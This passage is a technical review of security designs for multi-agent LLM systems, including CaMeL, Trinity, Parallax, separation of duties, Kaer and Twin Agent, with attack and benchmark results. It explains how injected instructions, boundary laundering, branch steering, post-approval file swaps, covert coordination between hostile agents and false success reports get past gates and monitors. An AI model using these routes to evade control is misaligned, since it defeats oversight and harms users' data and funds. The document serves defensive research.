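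Labels that specify who may read a value protect confidential data. If only employees may read the client database, the email policy can block any email that would send a value derived from it to an outside address, even if the program includes a step to send that email.

Someone still has to write and maintain these policies, and Willison thinks the design could fail there in practice. A loose policy may miss an attack, while a strict one may ask users so many questions that they start approving everything.

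The interpreter can also mislabel a value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a mathematical model of such systems. According to the summary of the problem in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL may leave a value marked as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition. For example, a program might set a payment to "standard" and change it to "urgent" if the email's sender asks for that. If the sender doesn't, the value stays "standard" and keeps its trusted label, although the email determined the result. Better tracking could fix this software fault, but until then the guarantee is weaker than the design suggests.

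### Security and completed tasks

The usual test for these defences is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or online banking, and 629 security test cases. CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" this benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing defence of the same name, tested CaMeL and found that none of the 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) when there was no attack, and it completed the user's task in 195 of the 629 attacked runs (31%). SecureClaw completed 59 tasks without an attack and the user's task in 356 of the attacked runs.

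*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is much more favourable, describing CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended system. The gap may arise because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results, and they note that CaMeL's developers had done the same. *SecureClaw* tested an adapted version of CaMeL, so the 30% figure may be too pessimistic for a careful installation. The findings on security are more consistent across these sources than the findings on task performance.

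CaMeL is also slow. According to *ToolFence* (2026), each task may require writing a program, running it, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

False records remain a problem. CaMeL's developers suggest saving money by using a smaller model for the quarantined role, since reading is easier than planning. But Wang and Mannby's results suggest that a weaker model is more likely to accept a forgery and leave out the signs of it. Their most direct remedy was to have the coordinator read the original record, which cut wrong answers from 15 in 40 to none. CaMeL can't use this remedy because its planner must not see outside text. A reasonable compromise would be to use a strong quarantined model with no tools, or to add a second quarantined model that checks each answer against the source.

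### Carrying the separation across several agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but in a system with a coordinator and executors, each executor may be an agent with its own planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL does not make the whole system secure.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a coordinator with two executors, one for a database and one for messages, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator and the database executor behaved correctly, since their planners never saw the database's contents. But the coordinator's program then inserted the summary into its request to the messaging executor. That executor treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's order, so its planner trusted the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants'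 details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that in any hierarchy where agents can pass tool results to one another as instructions, and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some ordinary request will make boundary laundering possible.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of named values, which the planner can use only by reference. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and values keep their labels when they pass between agents. In the invoice run, the coordinator could no longer send the payments executor a sentence containing text from an email. It would instead send the instruction "pay this amount to this account", with the amount and the account number as separate labelled values.

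To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several executors under a coordinator. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
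| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from putting CaMeL in each agent, though in theory this leaves a gap. This setup also stopped the OMNI-LEAK attack in all five trials. The attacks that still succeeded all used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL blocked those too. Neither defence can improve much on the newest models' results on this benchmark, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 is not necessarily immune just because no attacks on it succeeded. In a large public competition, attackers who adapted to their target succeeded against every leading model.

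These experiments ran without any security policies, so they tested only whether an attacker could change the sequence of actions. A false account number inside an otherwise correct payment would have gone through. The security proof covers only hierarchies in which each executor answers to one coordinator, not agents that share memory or communicate directly with each other.

A second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, measured how the defenses affect task completion when a coordinator directs four executors on industrial maintenance problems. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. A team that already uses CaMeL in each agent would therefore complete only slightly fewer tasks if it also protected the messages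 between agents, and the total loss may keep falling as models get better at writing plans.

### The cost of planning blind

Most of those failures occurred because the planner commits to a program before it knows what the tools will return, which is also the main objection to this family of designs. An ordinary agent can try something else when a result is unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow a path that its planner foresaw. In the example, the program can handle the twelfth invoice, which has no purchase order, because it includes a branch for that case. If the purchase order existed but someone had filed it under the supplier's old name, an ordinary coordinator might search again, while the fixed program would hold the invoice back.

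Worse, the program may carry on with the wrong data. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw executors fail to find data for the requested machine or dates and return data for similar ones instead. The coordinator's program, written in advance, used that data without detecting the substitution. In the invoice run, the file store might return last month's purchase order, and the program would pay against it.

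The problem is worse for longer and less predictable tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The planner has to write a response in advance for each window and error message that might appear.

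More branches also give an attacker more choices to influence. Hostile text can't add a path to the program, but it can affect which existing path the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. On average, 24 of the 40 branches in the computer-use plans depended on a model's output, compared with 2 of 4 on AgentDojo. A long plan with many branches might therefore let an attacker assemble a harmful sequence from steps the planner included for other situations.

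The objection is strong for open-ended work, such as research or repairing software, but much weaker for routine jobs. Paying invoices, for example, takes nearly the same steps every month, and an unusual case can wait for the manager. To recover some of the lost flexibility, some designs let the planner see a few restricted facts and then revise its plan.

### Trust in the planner

These designs protect a sound planner from hostile text, but they do not contain a hostile planner, because they treat its program as the definition of what the user wants. If the planner adds a twelfth payment that the user didn't request, the interpreter will try to carry it out like any other. The planner also treats the user's entire request as trusted, so if a manager pastes a stranger's email into the request, any injection in that email reaches the planner.

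Other software can at least inspect a written program before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts CaMeL's program into a map of every path it could take and checks that map against rules about the whole sequence of steps. A rule might forbid any payment before a lookup of the purchase order. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path to the planner, which has to repair the program. This catches careless plans before they run, but a hostile planner could satisfy a rule about the order of steps and still pay the wrong person.

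The labels are weak against such a planner too. In the scheme that Nikolaou and colleagues use, any value the planner writes directly into the program counts as trusted. A hostile planner could write in an attacker's account number, and a rule that refuses only untrusted account numbers would allow the payment. A rule that checks every account against the supplier register would stop it, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the program. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's policies can block some unsafe calls in this way even when the plan is corrupt. Designs that distrust the planner have to rely entirely on rules like the register check.

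## What can be guaranteed if the coordinator itself is hostile?

Designers can guarantee that a hostile coordinator never carries out certain actions, but not that its permitted actions serve the user. A policy gate provides this guarantee by checking every proposed action against rules the coordinator can't change. The guarantee holds regardless of the coordinator's goals or inputs, as long as the gate has no faults and nothing can bypass it. Tests so far suggest that such a gate is harder to build than the designs imply.

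### A planner that can read everything but do nothing

CaMeL keeps outside text away from its planner, then trusts the program the planner writes. Two designs from 2026, Trinity (Bhattarai and Vu, February) and Parallax (Fokou, April), instead let the planner read any email or web page, and their designers assume that it could already be working against the user. The planner has no direct access to tools and can only propose actions to other software.

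| | CaMeL | Trinity | Parallax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads outside text | A quarantined model without tools | The planner | The planner |
| Who acts | An interpreter that follows the planner's program | A worker, once the gate allows the action | An engine, once its own checks allow the action |
| Who is trusted | The planner, the interpreter and the policies | The gate, the data labels, the tool software and the log, but no language model | The engine, whose checks include a trained classifier and a second language model |

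Trinity and Parallax protect an uncompromised coordinator less than CaMeL does. A stranger's email could persuade the coordinator to propose something new, and the proposal would go through if the rules allowed it. But an attacker who takes over the coordinator gains only the powers the designers already expected it to abuse. A system can combine the approaches by putting a strict gate behind a coordinator that never reads outside text.

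Trinity's policy gate is a function, σ, that takes an action from a finite list, its parameters and the context, such as who the user is, and returns "allow" or "deny". Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that if σ always gives the same answer to the same input, contains no language model, has no faults and checks every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is off the list or that σ denies.

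This follows almost directly from the conditions. The theorem is useful because it covers every possible sequence of outputs, including those of a planner with its own harmful goals.

A hostile planner can still do harm through actions the rules allow. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a research assistant that can send email and declassify documents. One rule forbids emailing confidential content unless a declassification came first. If the planner may propose both actions and the gate doesn't reserve declassification for a person, a hostile planner can declassify a document and then email it. The theorem still holds, because σ allowed both steps.

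Trinity comes from a position paper with no experiments. The paper's standard for future tests is no forbidden tool calls and fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked.

In Fokou's early tests of Parallax, three language models refused every harmful request, so the tests gave no evidence about the checks behind the models. Fokou then bypassed the model and sent harmful tool calls straight to the engine, as a fully compromised planner would. With the default settings, the engine blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of the 50 legitimate actions. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the legitimate actions.

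Much of this protection is not a guarantee in Trinity's sense. The engine checks actions in four stages. Fokou reports that fixed policy rules stopped 43 attacks, a combination of pattern rules and a trained classifier stopped 163, a second language model stopped 73, and a simulated human decision stopped one. A trained classifier gives the same answer to the same input, but nobody can list in advance which inputs it will get wrong.

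Fokou also added rules after early tests exposed gaps, then reported results for the improved version. The figure of 277 therefore shows how well the rules fit these attacks, and new attacks might succeed more often. One known gap is that Parallax checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents, so a planner could write a harmful script in one action and run it in the next.

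### Separating the drafter from the approver

Accountants have long used separation of duties, the rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applies this rule to agents that run commands and change files on a computer. Jing treats the agent, or an attacker who has taken control of it, as the adversary. Jing names the design after a historical Chinese system of government in which one department drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out.

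An action passes through four roles:

1. The planner drafts the action. It can submit an ordinary command or a structured intent, which is a form with an operation from a closed list, the full location of each file and values of fixed types.
2. The policy gate compares the action with 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" sends the question to a person, and silence counts as a refusal.
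3. If the gate approves, it records a digest of the file that will run. A digest is a short value calculated from the exact bytes, so any change to the file gives a different digest. The approval is valid only for that digest.
4. The executor recalculates the digest, checks that nobody has used the approval before, marks it as used and runs the file.
5. The auditor reads the log at set times and reports anything unresolved. The planner can't write to the gate, the rules or the log.

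Suppose the coordinator prepares a file of the invoice run's payments for the bank. Each feature then prevents a different substitution.

| Feature | What the coordinator might substitute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structured intent | A forbidden action in disguise | It spells a command in an unusual way so that a search for forbidden words misses it |
| Approval tied to exact bytes | A different file after approval | It gets approval for eleven payments, then changes one account number |
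| Single-use approval | An old approval for a new run | It submits the approved file a second time and pays everyone twice |
| Log outside the planner's reach | A false history | It deletes the entry for a payment it wants to hide |

Jing added the second and third features after tests showed they were needed. An early version checked only the written request, so the planner could get approval and then swap the file. In a live test of seven such swaps, two deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven ran. Another version let the planner reuse an approval and blocked only 77.8% of the relevant attacks until Jing made approvals single-use.

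These were two of four faults in a program of only 1,635 lines. Jing found all four by running attacks rather than by reviewing the design. One fault made two kinds of request fail every time, which looked like extra strictness. Until Jing added a lock, the log also lost records when several processes wrote to it at once, from about 10% with two writers to 31% with eight. Trinity's theorem assumes a gate without faults, and Jing's experience suggests that even a small gate needs to be tested with live attacks before anyone relies on that assumption.

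### Jing's test results

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rules file. Jing ran them on eight variants of the system, from no protection to the full design.

The headline attack success rate covers the 117 disguised operations that could run. Without protection, 98.3% succeeded. A simple gate that searches commands for forbidden text cut this to 43.6%, and the full set of roles and approvals cut it to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox, an operating-system limit on which files a program can change, stopped most of the remaining attacks and brought the rate down to 7.7%, or nine cases.

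Tying approvals to exact bytes raised the share of blocked attacks on the approval process from 61.3% to 90.3%. It made no difference to the disguised operations, because they are a different kind of attack.

The full design wrongly refused six of the 54 normal tasks (11.1%). The gate refused none of the 54, but the sandbox stopped these six because it allowed changes in fewer places than the gate did. Jing first counted 11 refusals but removed five after finding that the simulation had treated reading a file as writing to it.

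The 7.7% is an estimate too, since Jing predicted what the sandbox would do instead of running every case through it. Jing later ran 94 of the disguised operations on a copy of the real system. Of the 66 that tested the sandbox, five took effect, or 7.6%. This rate is close to 7.7% only by coincidence. For the same 66 operations, the simulation had predicted a rate of 3.0%. It had predicted that five of the 94 would take effect, but none of those was among the five that did.

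The most serious of the five deleted a file outside the permitted area without warning. In the simulation, a sandbox that blocked writes to a location was also assumed to block deletions there, but this was false on a second disk volume. A separate comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. When Jing switched it off, 45 of 88 operations that had been refused or had otherwise failed went through, and no operation that had succeeded before now failed.

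All the headline rates count an "ask" verdict as permission, as if the agent approved its own request. This is a sensible worst case for a system that runs unattended, but a careful person would refuse some of these requests. The same rule raises the counts for the unprotected models in Jing's comparison. Jing told three models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, then gave each a smaller sample of 59 disguised operations. Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 and GPT-6 Astra all 59, but those totals include cases in which the model asked for confirmation.

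Jing's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher who tested their own software on one Windows computer. Jing set the benchmark in advance but then used it to find and repair faults in the system, which gave the final version an advantage on these attacks. The order of the results is more reliable than the exact rates. A gate helped a good deal, and a separate operating system limit stopped much of what the gate missed.

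Jing leaves out collusion between agents, which matters when the approver is also a language model. Jing does quote an industry analysis warning that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". If the coordinator can give orders to its approver, their duties are not really separated, even if the design shows them as separate components.

### A theorem for any planner

A gate that only checks whether an order obeys its rules can approve an order that the facts don't justify. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) add a check on the facts. They prove that if their robot's measurements are sound, it never takes an irreversible action when a precondition (a fact that must hold before the action may start) is false, whatever its planner proposes.

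The main example is a repair at an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A power unit has failed, and the inventory lists a spare module that turns out to be unusable. The remaining good modules are in units that are switched on. Removing one damages its connector permanently, so the robot needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive. A language model plans the repair, and a separate control program decides which of its proposals to run.

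The control program keeps a table that marks each fact as true, false or undecided. The table starts with facts that engineers established in advance, and after that only measurements can change it. The planner's claims never enter the table, and neither does the inventory. Two rules then govern what may run:

- A reversible action may run unless the table marks one of its preconditions as false.
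- An irreversible action may run only if the table marks every one of its preconditions as true.

If the planner proposes an irreversible action too early, the control program holds it back and selects the measurements that use the fewest resources to show whether the unconfirmed preconditions hold. Permission from Earth is one of these preconditions, and it can be confirmed only by sending a request and reading the reply.

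The theorem rests on several assumptions about the robot and its surroundings:

- The facts in the starting table are true.
- An action changes only the facts in its list of effects, and taking a measurement changes nothing.
- Some facts can change by themselves, such as whether a unit has power. The control program reads these immediately before each action, and they stay the same until the action starts.
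- A measurement may be inconclusive, but a conclusive one is always right.

The proof assumes that the table starts with no false entries and shows that it still has none after each step. A measurement can only add a true value. After an action, the control program measures the effects. It records conclusive results, which are true, and marks the rest as undecided, which makes no claim. Facts that the action didn't affect stay the same in the world and in the table, and facts that change by themselves are measured again before the next action.

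An irreversible action runs only when the table marks all its preconditions as true, so those preconditions are actually true when it runs. The proof does not depend on any property of the planner, so the result holds whether the planner is hostile or confused.

Huang, Wei and colleagues tested the design only in simulation. The system took no irreversible action on a false precondition in 21,000 simplified trials with perfect sensors, or in 58 detailed runs with a language model as the planner. In those 58 runs, the model proposed an irreversible action with an unsettled precondition 19 times during normal work. The researchers inserted four more such proposals, and the control program held back all 23.

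A version run for comparison accepts any action whose preconditions are not known to be false. In all but one of 28,000 trials of the repair, this version removed the module before Earth replied. Earth would have refused in about half of the trials.

The safety check added little delay. In the detailed runs, most of the measurements it required were single readings of a serial plate. Each reading took 5.7 seconds, although getting into position sometimes took much longer. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission. A stricter version that verified preconditions before every action, including reversible ones, took 1.50 times as long.

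The researchers also tested the effect of sensor errors. There were no hazardous actions at error rates up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. The simulated robot's measured error rate was 0.72%. But the errors in these trials were random, and no planner tried to exploit them. A hostile planner might request the same reading repeatedly until an error gave it the answer it wanted.

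The guarantee also depends on correctly classifying actions as reversible or irreversible. Picking up and putting down an object count as reversible, but in five of the 58 runs an object ended up where the robot couldn't retrieve it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. Huang, Wei and colleagues prove a separate result about finishing, but it requires a competent planner.

### Applying the theorem to payments

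A bank transfer is hard to reverse, so the invoice run could use the stricter rule for payments. The preconditions might be that the account is in the supplier register, the goods have arrived and nobody has already paid the invoice. The payments executor would check each one itself and ignore the coordinator's assurance that the goods had arrived.

The assumptions are harder to satisfy in an office. A robot can measure whether a unit has power, but a payments executor must rely on a written record to confirm a delivery. If the coordinator can make the file store mark the paper as delivered, that record is no longer reliable evidence.

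The supplier register causes a subtler problem if the coordinator can add accounts to it, which the designers might class as a reversible action because someone can remove an account later. The coordinator can then add a thief's account and order the payment. The account is in the register, as the precondition requires, so the thief gets the money even though the theorem holds. To prevent this, the designers must ensure that the coordinator can't change the records that the payment check relies on, even through another executor.

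### Harm through permitted payments

Faramesh is a policy gate that puts each proposed action into a standard form, decides whether to allow it and issues a signed authorisation for that action alone. Fatmi (2026) states that the gate does not address "intent correctness", meaning whether the action is what the user wanted. Fatmi argues that if the gate tried to judge this, it would lose its main advantage, which is that the same action under the same rules and conditions always gets the same decision.

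In Fatmi's own tests on one computer, tools refused all 10,000 direct calls that skipped the gate, and a million copies of one request never caused a second execution. But the results don't fully support the claim that nothing can bypass the gate. Fatmi defines coverage as the share of attempts that either had a valid authorisation or did not run, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, that means seven attempts in 10,000 ran without valid authorisation. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose.

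Suppose that the invoice run has a perfect gate with strict rules. Every payment must go to a registered account, match an open purchase order, stay within the amount of that order and settle an invoice that nobody has paid. A hostile coordinator can still do harm in several ways:

- It pays the paper supplier $1,240 for a delivery that arrived damaged, although the manager had written to say that the company would dispute the bill.
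- It pays a supplier that is secretly working with whoever corrupted the coordinator, and that has sent an invoice for work it never did under a real purchase order.
- It pays the least urgent invoices first, so that the account runs out before the electricity bill is due.
- It never orders one of the payments, and the supplier stops delivering.

The gate has no reason to refuse any of these payments. In the last case it has nothing to check, and it can't force the coordinator to submit the missing payment. The manager may not learn that the payment is missing unless the bank's confirmations reach them without passing through the coordinator.

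The gate limits how much money the coordinator can misdirect. If the open purchase orders total $30,000, false payments can cost the company at most $30,000, however much is in the account. This guarantee holds whatever the coordinator's goals are. It doesn't cover losses from unpaid bills or from information the coordinator has read, which need separate limits.

Designers can add rules to prevent some of these harms. For example, a rule could require a delivery note from the warehouse, stored in a system the coordinator can't write to. This works when the rule depends on a fact that software can check. But nobody can write a rule for every circumstance in which a manager would object to a payment. Bhattarai and Vu concede that no program can decide for every possible action whether it is safe, and they recommend cautious rules that will sometimes block legitimate work.

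The alternative is to have another model judge whether an action makes sense, as Parallax does in its third stage. That model is given the proposed action but not the conversation or the task, which makes it harder to manipulate but leaves it unable to judge some actions. The three attacks that got past the default settings all involved such actions: deleting a temporary file, sending data to a plausible web address and listing the computer's settings. Each could be a normal part of one task and harmful in another.

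Giving the judging model more context would help only if the context came from somewhere other than the coordinator. The model could receive the manager's original order and the invoices directly, although the invoices would expose it to hostile text from strangers. It might then detect that the manager had disputed the paper bill. It would still be a language model making a judgment, so it could lower the risk of a harmful payment but not eliminate it.

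## How narrow can the messages between coordinator and executors be made?

An executor can often report to the coordinator by picking a value from a short fixed list. This protects the coordinator from an executor that is hostile or has read hostile text, because the executor has no room to write a hidden instruction. Orders are harder to narrow because they have to specify the work, but narrowing them protects the executors, and everything they can affect, from a bad coordinator. A narrow format doesn't ensure that a message is true, and one false value can be enough to trigger a payment.

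### From free text to references

The table below lists forms in which the mail reader in the invoice run could report on the seventh message, with the capacity of each in bits. A choice among N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one.

| Form | Example | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | A summary of 1,000 bytes | 8,000 bits |
| Short text | A hint of 100 one-byte characters | 800 bits |
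| Typed field | An amount from $0.00 to $9,999.99 | 20 bits |
| Fixed list | One of 16 statuses, such as "invoice" or "reminder" | 4 bits |
| Yes or no | Whether the message is an invoice | 1 bit |
| Reference | The label $message-7, which software assigns | None of the message's content |

Twenty reports from the 16-value list carry at most 80 bits, the same as ten characters of text. A single free-text summary can carry a hundred times as much.

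The list also prevents a hostile executor from addressing an instruction to the coordinator, which reads only phrases that the designers wrote. This works only if the coordinator is sound. If the coordinator and the mail reader were both hostile and shared a code, they could pass on an eight-digit account number (about 27 bits) in seven reports. They might also communicate outside the intended interface, for example through the timing of their messages.

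A reference gives the coordinator nothing to read but, as in the dual-model pattern, the value behind it may still be false.

### One bit can trigger a payment

Limiting how much an executor can tell the coordinator doesn't limit what the coordinator does in response. Suppose the mail reader can answer only "invoice" or "not an invoice", and the coordinator pays every invoice. A compromised mail reader can then cause a false payment of $1,240 with one bit.

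A short list lets designers examine each value in advance. With 16 statuses, they can work out the worst response to each one and require a second source for any status that leads to a payment. They can't check every sequence of reports this way, because 20 reports from that list can form about 10²⁴ sequences, so they also need to limit the number of reports or their total effect.

### Failure reports from a fixed list

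Where CaMeL fixes its program in advance, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, let the planner revise its plan during the work without reading anything an executor writes. Their system, also called Kaer, assumes that the planner is sound and that any executor may be hostile. It works as follows:

1. The user submits a task with a list of permitted capabilities. The planner, a language model, divides the task into subtasks. Each subtask has one executor, a set of capabilities, a written instruction and any earlier results it needs.
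2. Software checks the plan. The executor must offer the capabilities its subtask uses, and the user must have permitted them. Each executor also has a policy listing the others that may receive its results.
3. The executor works through a gateway, which blocks any tool outside the subtask's capabilities.
4. If the executor reports success, the software stores its result for later executors, and the planner never reads it. If it reports failure, it picks one or more reasons from a fixed list, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted".
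5. The planner receives the reasons with suggested repairs. It can run a subtask again, rewrite its instruction, change its capabilities or give it to another executor. It can also add or remove subtasks and change which results each one receives. It can't alter finished work.
6. The software checks the repaired plan against the same policies. Any capability outside the user's list needs the user's approval. The task ends if the failures exceed a fixed number.

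An executor can choose from 12 of the 13 reasons on the list. It may choose several at once, so one failure report carries just under 12 bits.

Suppose again that the twelfth purchase order is filed under the supplier's old name. The file store can report "information not found", and the planner can then instruct the file store to try another source. Limiting messages in this way prevents a malicious file store from getting the planner to run a script, but it also prevents a properly working one from passing on the old name if it finds it.

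To test the design, Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark of 14 tasks with obstacles that appear only during the work, such as a broken document reader or a figure that exists only on a web page. In the attacked runs, the executor that reads files was hostile and pursued one of 14 goals, such as getting another executor to run a planted script. Each system had 820 attacked runs and 70 ordinary runs per model. In the table, the first number is the attack success rate and the second is the share of ordinary runs that completed the task.

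| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 7.7% / 64.3% | 12.0% / 65.7% | 20.1% / 41.4% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 24.3% / 74.3% | 23.7% / 60.0% | 27.7% / 51.4% |
| ControlValve, which fixes the permitted order of executors in advance | 30.2% / 54.3% | 19.6% / 34.3% | 21.3% / 54.3% |
| Magentic-One, without a defence | 65.0% / 91.4% | 52.2% / 78.6% | 49.9% / 84.3% |

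The first two rows differ only in the form of the failure reports, so they show the effect of the list. It cut successful attacks by about two thirds with Sol, half with Terra and a quarter with DeepSeek. Task completion was ten points lower with two of the models and six points higher with the third. This is weak evidence that the list reduces completion, because each figure comes from only 70 runs. The gap in completion to the undefended system is much larger, at 27 points with Sol. With both GPT models, Kaer solved the same eight tasks and rarely completed the other six. Most of those six depended on something an executor discovered during the task, such as where the data was.

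In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the hostile executor avoided the failure reports by claiming success and put an instruction in its result, which a later executor followed. Kaer narrows what reaches the planner, but the planner's orders and the results passed between executors are still free text.

The attack also worked when the hostile executor skipped its work and reported that it was done, succeeding in 34% of runs with Sol. It never succeeded against Magentic-One with that model, because Magentic-One's coordinator reads the replies and can detect that the work is missing. Limiting what a coordinator reads makes it harder to hijack, but also makes it less able to detect problems such as skipped work.

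Mallick and colleagues recovered some of this oversight by having a separate model call check each result against its instruction. The call can only accept the result or reject it with reasons from the same list, so hostile text can't reach the planner even if it misleads the check. In tests where the hostile executor always reported success, the check cut the attack success rate from about 13% to 3.2% with both GPT models.

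A hostile executor can also choose which reasons for failure to report based on how the planner will respond. If it keeps reporting that an input is missing, the planner may send it results from other subtasks. Mallick and colleagues acknowledge that Kaer limits this attack but does not prevent it. The policies still restrict which results the executor can receive, and each report uses up part of the failure allowance.

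### Short hints in free text

The planner in Kaer can't learn anything that the designers left off the list. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows free text but caps its length. Of its two nearly identical agents, the Explore Agent reads untrusted text but can't act, while the Safe Agent acts but can't read that text. At each step, the Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint about what to do next. Since both know the history of the task, the hint only has to supply what the Safe Agent is missing.

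Software cuts off or blocks hints longer than the limit, which was 100 characters in two benchmarks and 200 in a third. A detector, another language model, blocks hints that look like prompt injections. In the invoice run, 100 characters would be enough for the supplier's old name, which Kaer's list can't express, but also for a false account number.

The table again gives the attack success rate first and the share of tasks completed second.

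| Benchmark and model | Undefended agent | Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software, GPT-5.2 | 97.0% / 61.2% | 0.0% / 62.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% / 61.9% | 0.1% / 62.9% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 10.0% / 95.0% | 3.3% / 95.0% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.7% / 96.7% | 3.3% / 93.3% |

In the software repair tasks, the attacks were in the bug reports, which the Safe Agent couldn't read. The short hints let the system perform as well as the undefended agent, whereas a version that allowed no hints completed none of the repairs. On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30.9% of the tasks. Hu and colleagues had reduced its retries to save computing time, and they note that its developers reported about 35%. Twin Agent lowered completion in one part of AgentDojo, the workplace chat tasks, from 90.5% to 66.7%.

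Hu and colleagues also built an attack specifically to defeat Twin Agent, which these attacks were not designed to do. They used an automated search to find hostile hints that fit within the limit, then wrote bug reports that made the Explore Agent copy out those hints every time. Even so, the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in only 11 of 232 repairs (4.7%). Hu and colleagues reran those 11 cases five times each without another success, which suggests that chance played a large part. But an attacker who can file many bug reports may need only one of them to work.

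The cap also applies to each hint separately, so twenty hints can carry 2,000 characters, twice as much as the free-text summary in the first table. Hu and colleagues optimised their hostile hints for a single step and did not build an attack spread over several steps because of the expense. Their defence relies on the observation that short injections rarely fool the strongest models, and they say it offers no formal guarantee. With a cap of 50 or 100 characters, the defended agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended one. Longer hints improved task completion but also let more attacks through.

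### Labels that change whom the coordinator trusts

Coordinators also receive information that nobody intended as part of a report, such as the name of the model behind an executor. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels with this kind of information affect which executors a coordinator trusts. Each coordinator could consult four executors, one of which had a hidden harmful goal. The labels gave each executor's model, its tier (top or budget) or whether it belonged to the coordinator's model family. They could be true, false or hidden. The tests covered 1,890 tasks and produced 27,826 valid runs.

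A family label carries only one bit, which indicates whether the executor belongs to the coordinator's family. The coordinators obtained the harmful executor's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that response determined what the system did rose from 18.1% to 25.3%.

The labels may not account for the whole difference, because the models behind them also change in the examples that Mao and colleagues print. Another language model scored the runs, although it agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 96.

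Mao and colleagues tested three remedies with one coordinator model, MiniMax M3, in three agent programs. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, though the harm remaining at the end of a run rose slightly in two of the programs. Proving that the labels were genuine increased that harm in all three programs. Proof of identity can stop an impostor, but it gives the coordinator another reason to trust a genuine model that gives harmful advice. Designers should therefore leave out any label that the coordinator doesn't need for choosing an executor.

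### Orders from a planner that can't see the files

Designers who restrict the coordinator's orders must decide in advance what it may request. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a company that wants to use a planner on someone else's servers without showing it private files. Local software identifies each file's type, removes names and secrets, replaces exact values with broad categories, and gives the planner the resulting description in a fixed format. An invoice might become "artifact_17, a document, recent, medium-sized, can be compared".

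The planner can then request only operations from a fixed list, such as comparing artifact_17 with artifact_22. A local gatekeeper checks that the operation is allowed for those files, asks a person if necessary, and runs it on the real data. The gatekeeper simplifies the result in the same way before the planner receives it.

Yu and colleagues recommend operations at the level of one step in the work, such as checking a file for security faults. An order to "process the project" is too broad because it leaves all the real planning to the local software, while an order to read line 42 of a file is too detailed because it lets the planner recover the contents one line at a time.

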